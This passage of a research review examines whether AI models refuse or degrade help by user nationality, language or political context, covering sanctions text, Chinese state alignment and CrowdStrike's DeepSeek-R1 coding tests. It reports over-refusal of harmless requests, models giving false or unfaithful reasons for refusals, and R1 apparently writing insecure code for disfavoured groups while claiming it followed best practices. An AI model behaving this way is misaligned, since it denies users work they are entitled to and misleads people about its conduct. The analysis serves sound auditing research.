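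The restrictive countries differ from the permissive ones in many ways besides their speech laws, including press freedom and how often English-language news links them with repression. Ten jurisdictions are too few to separate these influences statistically. An experiment could instead give the model two descriptions of an invented country, identical except that one mentions a law against insulting the president. More refusals for that version would show that mentioning a law in the prompt increases refusals, but not that laws in the training data have the same effect.

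There is evidence that models defer to rules in general. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) tested 18 model versions from seven families on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, including ones that raised no separate safety concern. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help.

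A model could therefore produce a refusal like the ones about Thailand just because it learned about the law from the web and learned in post-training to defer to rules. Similarly, a news story that taught a model that Iran is under embargo might contribute to a refusal even if the model had never trained on a notice turning Iranians away.

### What a legal reason proves

In one refusal, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it could not produce anything that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to royalty. DeepSeek-V3.2 declined to write a flyer criticizing the Saudi government, on the grounds that it might break Saudi law, endanger people or interfere in a sovereign state. Such replies show that a model has learned about the law and connects it with the request, but not that the law caused the refusal, because a model can give a plausible reason that has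 little to do with how it reached its answer.

Some of the reasons given for refusals in the audit were false. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer against Erdogan, it wrote that it would not target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured this kind of mismatch by changing one detail of a question and comparing that detail's effect on the answer with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders, it still picked the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. On a separate task about social bias, explanations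 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also hid the influence of safety measures, so a model could easily give some other reason for a refusal caused by safety training.

Explanations are not worthless, though. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. They had other models predict how each one would answer a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. If A is the predictors' accuracy, the gain from the explanation is:

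gain = (A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer (7.7% for GPT-5.2). The tasks did not involve refusals, so explanations of refusals could be more or less reliable than these.

The same approach would work for sanctions. If a model refused to help an Iranian in Tehran on the grounds that US law prohibits serving residents of Iran, researchers could resend the request with the user's location changed to Toronto. The refusal should disappear if the stated reason was the real one.

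A legal reason that a model gives in its reasoning, before it answers, may be better evidence of why it answered as it did than one in the final reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that the reasoning text affects whether open reasoning models refuse. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that these models' reasoning is not an entirely faithful account of how they reach an answer.

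Models seem to be citing legal reasons for refusals more often. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to copy out 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues during the summer of 2025. They write that refusals citing legal risk were "far more common" in GPT-5 than in GPT-4, but give no count. GPT-5 refused less overall (1.2% of pages, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1). The legal reasons concerned defamation, copyright and classified information, none of which depends on who the user is. The copyright refusals were also mistaken or at least overcautious, since Wikipedia's license allows people to copy its text if they credit the source.

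This trend is weak evidence that models are learning more from compliance text, because newer models may simply give more reasons of every kind. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and Llama 3.1 8B gave none in 77%, while newer models usually explained theirs. The most common reasons also change between models. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 gave that reason for not repeating a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, even though Dai and colleagues recorded more than 380 cases in which it had repeated a longer page.

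Laws might also influence refusals that never mention them. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, the same week Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion medication. The refusals cited dangerous procedures and medical dosages, not the law. The timing may be a coincidence, and the increase came from only two pages. But if the bill contributed, the sudden change would suggest an update by the developer rather than an effect of the pretraining data. Counting only refusals that mention sanctions could therefore miss some that sanctions law influenced and include others that it did not.

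Legal language in the request can cause refusals too. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested four small models on harmless prompts that touched on sensitive subjects. The models refused more of them when the prompt began by saying the request came from a lawyer or a court. The researchers adapted the court wording from prompts in use at a national supreme court, according to a later version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). An audit of nationality should therefore avoid mentioning visas or export licenses for only some of its users, because the legal vocabulary could itself raise refusals.

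### Refusals across languages

Auditors often vary the prompt language instead of the user's nationality. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Refusals made up 3.3% of the 156,486 responses. YandexGPT and GigaChat refused very often in Russian, and YandexGPT also did so in Spanish. Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese than in other languages, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic.

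State alignment could explain some of these results, but it is hard to see how it explains the Arabic result, because the models' developers are French and Chinese. Lack of knowledge is probably part of the reason, since some responses counted as refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person. The two Russian models also gave many identical preset replies, which probably came from a filter outside the models.

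Uneven safety training can make a model refuse more often in English than in other languages, or the reverse. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, probably because developers do most of their safety training in English. About three-fifths of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. In *IndicSafe* (2026), by contrast, an older version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of prompts in Punjabi, and refusal rates for harmless prompts varied widely between models and South Asian languages.

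Models tend to refuse harmful requests less often in languages that are scarce in their training data, as Neuwinger and colleagues also found. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the models' internal activity still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages, even though they refuse less. A model could similarly associate Iran with sanctions in every language but act on the association only in the languages its safety training covered well. Widely used languages also differ, as the lawyer and court wording affected refusals much less in German than in French.

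Deliberate restrictions may apply equally in different languages. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek refused 31.4% of pages on subjects sensitive in China when asked in English and 30.5% when asked in Chinese.

### One language in two scripts

Prompts in Persian and English differ in grammar, vocabulary and translation quality as well as in language. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided these differences by writing the same Chinese sentences in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. If censored training data affects a model, its answers in Simplified Chinese should be closer to what China's government allows than its answers in Traditional Chinese.

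One audit tested how seven Western models described 582 subjects censored on the Chinese internet, 500 people detained for exercising their rights and 65 other sensitive subjects. It included 491 ordinary nouns as a control. Each prompt was repeated ten times between November 2024 and January 2025, so these models are now old.

When asked about Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their festivals and dances and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. Across all the sensitive subjects, four of the seven models gave significantly less opinionated answers in Simplified characters. But two of those four, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also answered significantly differently in the two scripts when asked about ordinary nouns, which censorship can't explain. The scripts may differ in the amount and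 kind of text available, even on harmless subjects.

The results for refusals went the other way, with 9,835 in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified. The censored-data account would predict more in Simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 1,727 of the 1,985 extra refusals, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, which suggests that ordinary safety rules caused many of them. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, so almost any gap in refusals would have supported their hypothesis.

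Censored text therefore seems to affect what a model writes about China more than whether it answers. The shift that Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English answers also fits this pattern. The distinction matters for compliance text because its main predicted effect is refusal. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the user's language, "not location", predicts how closely the answers resemble censored text, but they did not vary location, so their test supports only the claim about language.

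### The search engine behind a Persian answer

A chatbot that searches the web can also answer differently in two languages because it finds different pages. In early 2026, Gazzetta and the fact-checking project Factnameh, two groups that study information about Iran, published an audit of how six models answered political questions in Persian. They described what seemed to be each model's own way of choosing sources, but later learned that their testing platform had sent DeepSeek's and Mistral's searches to an outside search index called Exa. They withdrew the reports and repeated the study in August.

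Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* (2026) tested seven models with 36 prompts in Persian and 12 in English, on subjects including protests, the hijab and the nuclear program. All seven models answered using the search engine Exa, and five also answered using their own search tools. Running each prompt twice in each setup produced 1,152 answers. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 0 meant declining to answer, 1 meant following the Iranian state's narrative and 3 meant challenging it.

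With the shared index, the models' average scores ranged from 2.42 to 2.50. With their own search tools, the averages ranged from 2.42 to 2.61, a spread more than twice as wide, so much of the apparent difference between models came from the search layer. The comparison is slightly uneven because DeepSeek and Qwen took part only in the shared-index test. Both spreads are small, and between 4% and 21% of prompts got a different score on the second run, so some of the variation could be chance.

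The models also searched the web at different rates in the two languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for 54% of the English prompts but only 21% of the Persian ones. An Iranian asking in Persian would therefore more often get an answer based only on the model's training data. That answer could be worse or out of date even if nothing in the training data made the model less willing to help Iranians.

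None of the 1,152 answers was a refusal, which is good evidence that neither the Persian language nor Iranian politics is enough to make these 2026 models refuse. But the prompts asked for information, which sanctions seldom restrict. No prompt involved a user who said they were Iranian and wanted help with software or a bank account.

The sources in the audit also suggest that Persian and Chinese text may affect models differently. On the shared index, about a third of the citations went to outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian, and fewer than 16% went to sources linked to Iran. If the Persian text in training data has a similar mix, which Gazzetta did not test, it would contain less of the local government's messaging than Chinese text does.

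### Why language is a poor stand-in for nationality

A gap between Persian and English answers could come from censored data, weaker language skills, uneven safety training or a search tool that runs less often, even if the model doesn't treat Iranians differently.

| User's stated nationality | Refused in English | Refused in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 4% | 9% |
| Iranian | 6% | 10% |

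Most of the gap of 6 percentage points between Iranians writing in Persian and Portuguese people writing in English comes from the language. Nationality makes a difference of only 2 points in English and 1 in Persian. Only an audit that tested all four combinations of nationality and language could show this.

Using language as a substitute for nationality could also hide a real gap. Many Iranians use English for technical questions, and much of the compliance text that models train on is in English. If training on that text led a model to refuse Iranians, the effect might be strongest when they wrote in English and said where they were from, and an audit that used only Persian prompts could miss it.

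Language also groups people whom sanctions law treats differently. Cubans share Spanish with Mexicans and Spaniards, and North Koreans share Korean with South Koreans. Researchers could run a better test by sending the same harmless requests in Spanish, some from users who say they are Cuban and some from users who say they are Mexican. The model's skill in Spanish and its safety training in that language would be the same for both groups.

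## Chinese models and deliberate state alignment

China's government restricts in some detail what AI developers' public chatbots may write. Chinese models are therefore the best place to study how deliberate political restrictions affect a model's helpfulness, and whether the effects extend to people and tasks outside the rules. None of the studies below measured or varied compliance text, so the comparison with it is indirect.

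### What Chinese rules require

China's basic rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must screen outputs and retrain models to prevent illegal content. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered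 by November 2025.

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), sets out how developers must meet these duties. Before collecting data from a source, they must check a sample of it, and if more than 5% contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, they may not use the source. A source can be an entire website, so the rule can exclude one whose pages are 90% harmless. Developers must then filter all their training data, including pretraining data, and treat the safety of the model's answers as a main measure of quality during training. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered". In a note on the English translation,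 an editor questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

According to CEIAS, providers submit 2,000 questions for the approval test, and the model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. The harmless questions are not public, and the companies probably write them themselves, so a model could pass while still refusing harmless requests that resemble sensitive ones.

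If a recent Chinese base model were less helpful to some group, state alignment could be the cause, because developers must filter pretraining data and may have removed text about that group. But the standard that requires this filtering took effect in November 2025, ten months after the release of DeepSeek-R1, the model that most of the debate concerns. The rules in force when R1 was released included the Interim Measures. A technical document from February 2024 also had sections on a keyword library, test questions and refusal questions, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

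### CrowdStrike's coding tests

The best-known evidence that Chinese political alignment affects ordinary work comes from CrowdStrike, a US security company. It ran the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add, on 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added a client, a place or group, or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of this prompt and sent every task five times with each, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

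An AI judge scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the responses as a check, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge could see who the client was. If it could, some of the measured bias might have come from the judge.

R1's programs were vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no client or place, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% relative to the baseline, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all made the code significantly less secure, but it gives a rate only for the Tibetan control system.

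In one CrowdStrike example, R1 was asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It wrote secret values directly into the program, produced code that was not valid PHP, and told the user that the result followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test with several triggers in one prompt, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group, with accounts, stored passwords and an administrator's page. It never added a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were milder.

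R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 reasoned that the group was sensitive and that helping "might be against policies", planned the program in detail, and then refused in one line. A lack of skill can't explain these refusals because R1 had already planned the program, and an outside filter can't explain them because CrowdStrike ran the weights directly.

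A smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's answers, often had even stronger biases. Meta did its pretraining, so training on another model's answers may be enough to pass on a bias.

### How strong the coding evidence is

The refusal result is large, but the code security result is fragile. Each wording produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also had 250 responses, the difference would be barely significant (p = 0.03), and five answers to the same task are not really independent. Among 120 alternative wordings, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst results, and notes that it gives no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet outside industrial control systems. CrowdStrike also has a commercial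 interest in the subject, since it sells security software and its report ends by inviting readers to try it.

The Tibetan example changes both the place and the type of system. Code for an industrial control system might be harder or riskier to write wherever the system is. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether mentioning an industry affects the security of generated code, using eight sectors that included power grids and nuclear reactors. The researchers' tools flagged 14.0% of programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from industry prompts, which is not a significant difference. This is evidence against a general effect of industrial wording, but it is weak evidence about R1, which produced code for only 43% of the prompts. The researchers capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off R1's reasoning before it reached any code.

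CrowdStrike's November 2025 report is often confused with earlier figures from its tests, which the Washington Post reported in September, before the company had published its method. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the newspaper as reporting flaws in 22.8% of R1's answers when the request was for an industrial control system, and in 42.1% when the Islamic State would be running it. R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% for Falun Gong. DeepSeek had not officially responded when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

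The two sets of figures may not be comparable, and the November report does not repeat the 22.8% or the 42.1%. But if R1's rate for an industrial control system with no place mentioned was also about 22.8% in the November tests, nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2% came from the type of system rather than the mention of Tibet.

One independent attempt to repeat the finding failed. On the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four tests carried out with a colleague in a research training program. They compared two of CrowdStrike's main triggers with a control:

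- An AI judge scored code for 20 tasks, with five answers to each, on a scale of 1 to 5.
- A judge answered a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw in each program.
- R1 solved programming problems that had nothing to do with security.
- An automated code scanner, which needs no AI judge, checked 282 samples from a published security benchmark.

None of the tests found a noticeable difference, but this is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it sounds. With 100 answers per trigger, as in the first test, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time. That test also rated 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for them to get worse. The scanner avoids that problem, but scanners miss vulnerabilities. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran had people check 90 programs from categories in which their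 scanners had found nothing, 24 were vulnerable. The pair also say that they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

Their refusal results are harder to reconcile with CrowdStrike's. When they told R1 that they worked for a Falun Gong-based company that wanted to promote the group's ideology and take over its Chinese competitors, R1 solved the problems normally. It refused only after they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate may therefore depend heavily on the task or the wording.

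Results may also depend on where the model is hosted. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon did not. Two studies of "DeepSeek-R1" may therefore have tested versions that behave differently.

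### Explanations for the insecure code

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts gave the Washington Post three possible explanations for the effect on code, if it is real. The model might be sabotaging the work under government directives. Its training data might contain worse code from places like Tibet and Xinjiang. Or it might infer, without being instructed, that it should write bad code when told that a region is rebellious.

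Nobody has produced a directive of the first kind, and CrowdStrike itself considered it unlikely, in its November report, that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The second explanation could apply to Tibet, but Falun Gong is a spiritual movement with no local programming community to imitate. The third is hard to test because the motive it describes might never appear in the model's reasoning.

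CrowdStrike's preferred explanation in November was emergent misalignment. On this view, training the model to favor the Communist Party's positions also taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that association led it to write bad code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that bad behavior can stay hidden until a particular context triggers it, including in DeepSeek-V3.1, but those models had been trained on insecure code. CrowdStrike has no evidence that political training alone has this effect, and it says it lacks the information to identify the cause.

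A commenter on Slashdot raised a more mundane possibility, distraction. A model that uses part of its reasoning to consider whether a to-do list should be different for Falun Gong has less reasoning left for writing the list. Irrelevant details about people do change the code models write. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,055 programming problems, with and without a description combining the developer's nationality, gender and level of experience (*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*). The descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct programs by 1.54 percentage points on average, but GPT-OSS-120B did better with every description. Distraction could account for small changes in either direction, but it would not explain why politically sensitive names do more damage than other names, if they do.

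*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and describes a way to measure its causal effect on answers to 30 political questions. Researchers could suppress this feature while one of these models writes code for a Uyghur client to test whether political alignment makes the code worse.

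### Refusals on political subjects

The evidence that Chinese models restrict political content is much stronger. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model each question in about 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

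Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu then tested whether censored training data could explain the gap. If it did, the models should refuse more in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. A general lack of skill is not a good explanation either, because the gap between the two groups shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least of the Chinese models. This would make sense if regulation increased refusals, but it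 is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the result. They don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

Other work finds a larger role for language. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) compared what American and Chinese models wrote about 60 political issues and found that, on issues concerning China, the prompt language mattered more than the model's origin. This is compatible with the result above, because that study mainly measured whether models answer, while this one measured the slant of what they write. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found effects of both origin and language in a ten-point test about Taiwan. DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2.5 scored one out of ten in both Chinese and English, while several Western models scored lower in Chinese than in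 English. Developers' choices therefore seem to explain most of the refusals, and censored text seems to explain some of the slant.

The clearest evidence of what Chinese models restrict comes from the matched prompts that Liu and colleagues used. Besides measuring the gap of about 62 percentage points between requests set in China and abroad, they compared requests to organize other people with requests to research or write something alone. The four Chinese models refused 59.7% of the requests to organize and 32.6% of the others. They refused more than half of the requests to organize people even when the aim was to support the government. Learning only to protect the government from criticism would not explain those refusals. They do fit research on Chinese censorship, which finds that the authorities worry more about collective action than about complaints, and the registration rule, which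 singles out services with a capacity for "social mobilization".

The models also refused more than that research would predict, including 41.7% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. Yet when asked to classify the requests, three of the four models labeled such criticism correctly 95.2% of the time. For apolitical community events, asking for help with organizing raised refusals by only 8 percentage points.

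The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. This was partly because the models more often avoided the task in Chinese without refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels. Such deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit of sanctions effects that counted only refusals could similarly miss a model that tells every Iranian user to consult a lawyer instead of helping.

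Liu and colleagues can't say what caused these results. They counted blocks by the companies' platforms as refusals, so part of the gap could come from filters outside the models. They list regulatory caution, spillover from safety training and the makeup of the training data as possible causes.

### Effects beyond politics

If state alignment spread widely, Chinese models would also do worse on everyday subjects. CEIAS tested this in April 2026 by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The topics ranged from food and geography to elections, human rights and international sanctions. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far Chinese official messaging had displaced information about the country, and CEIAS counted a score of 2 or 3 as a failure.

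Outside Taiwan, 551 of the 5,760 English answers failed, or just under 10%. Failures were concentrated on political topics, and none of the four models failed on food, geography, history or education. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then described China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

| Model | Failed, ten most sensitive topics, English | Same topics, Mandarin | Failed, all 40 topics about Taiwan |
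|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |

The answers on everyday subjects were free of political content, except on Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. So a political rule can affect the answer to a harmless question that contains a sensitive name. Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

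For every other country, CEIAS found that scores depended on the topic rather than the country. These countries included Cuba, Iran and Russia, so Chinese models don't appear to treat the targets of US sanctions differently in this respect. But the scores measured only the insertion of Chinese messaging. A short, wrong or unhelpful answer about Iran would have scored 0 as long as it left China out. CEIAS also ran each question only once per language, through a service that passes requests to different hosts, which may add their own instructions. All the questions were about countries, so CEIAS did not test how the models answer those countries' citizens.

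### Orders and side effects

A government can order models to avoid a subject without wanting them to write worse code for a group of people. The evidence of intent is strongest for political refusals. The rules describe the content that developers must prevent, the CAC checks for it, and the models' refusals match it fairly well. According to Pan and Xu, the CAC reported during a 2025 enforcement campaign that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political content. CEIAS describes a China Media Project investigation in which Qwen3 produced internal guidelines telling it to keep answers about China positive but to be neutral about Kenya or Belgium. A model seems unlikely to learn that from web text alone.

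The refusal to write ordinary software for Falun Gong is a less certain case. China bans the group, so a developer might well want its model to refuse. But the published rules cover content, with little about who the software is for. A login page is the same content whoever uses it, and under the Standardization Administration of China's standard, a model should answer a request for one.

The most likely explanation is that developers restrict their models more than the rules require. A company can lose its license to operate over a forbidden answer, while a needless refusal does it little harm as long as the model passes a test that the company largely wrote itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why the refusals they found were so broad. The same incentive drives over-compliance with sanctions, but in China it would affect the model through its developer's training choices rather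 than through text the model happened to learn from.

Insecure code seems the least likely behavior to have been ordered. The standard calls for accurate and useful answers, and CEIAS lists discrimination among the risks that developers must test for, so code that exposes Uyghurs' personal data would conflict with the written rules. It would also be a strange form of repression, since any criminal could exploit the flaws and the client could discover them. Secret instructions are possible, but ordinary distraction, chance or a side effect of political training would each explain the flaws with fewer assumptions.

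### Comparison with compliance text

US sanctions text would affect different groups, because no US embargo covers Falun Gong, Tibet, Taiwan or the Uyghurs as a people. If web text about sanctions had caused R1's refusals, the Western models that CrowdStrike tested should also have refused requests mentioning Falun Gong, since they presumably trained on much of the same text. Compliance text also couldn't explain a missing login check, although it could explain a refusal or a legal warning.

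This makes compliance text a poor explanation for what CrowdStrike found. But the test doesn't show whether such text affects Iranians, because none of its clients came from Iran, Russia, North Korea or Cuba.

No published coding test seems to have checked whether American models do worse work for people from countries that the US government opposes. Gupta and colleagues found that the developer's description had no systematic effect on code security in two American models, but the nationalities were Brazilian, Indian and Spanish, and none of those countries is under a US embargo. They chose those three because members of the team could recognize the cultural cues.

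The nearest result comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that American models also refused more political requests set in China than in other countries. China is a US rival, so this could look like a mirror image of the Chinese models' behavior, but it could also be caution about the danger to protesters. Every other country in the experiment was a democracy, so adding Russia, Cuba and Saudi Arabia would help tell these explanations apart. Saudi Arabia also punishes protest but is a US partner. If American models refused as often for Saudi Arabia as for Russia, danger would be a better explanation than US policy.

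*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* also asked 100 questions on subjects politically sensitive in the United States, and found no significant differences between the models. Its method looks for models that differ from the rest, so it could not detect a bias they all share. That is a serious limitation here, because compliance text would probably affect every model trained on the English-language web.

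Researchers could easily adapt CrowdStrike's template by keeping the 50 coding tasks and changing the client to a community group in Toronto run by Iranians, Cubans, Russians, Yemenis, Uyghurs or Portuguese people. They would need about 410 independent responses per group, rather than CrowdStrike's 250, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%.

The team could distinguish the two explanations by running the test on both American and Chinese models. If compliance text is the cause, both should refuse Iranians and Cubans more often but write them equally secure code. If Chinese state alignment is the cause, only the Chinese models should give the Uyghur group worse results. If American models refused the Iranian group and Chinese models did not, the cause would more likely be American developers' own training than web text that both sets of models learned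 from.
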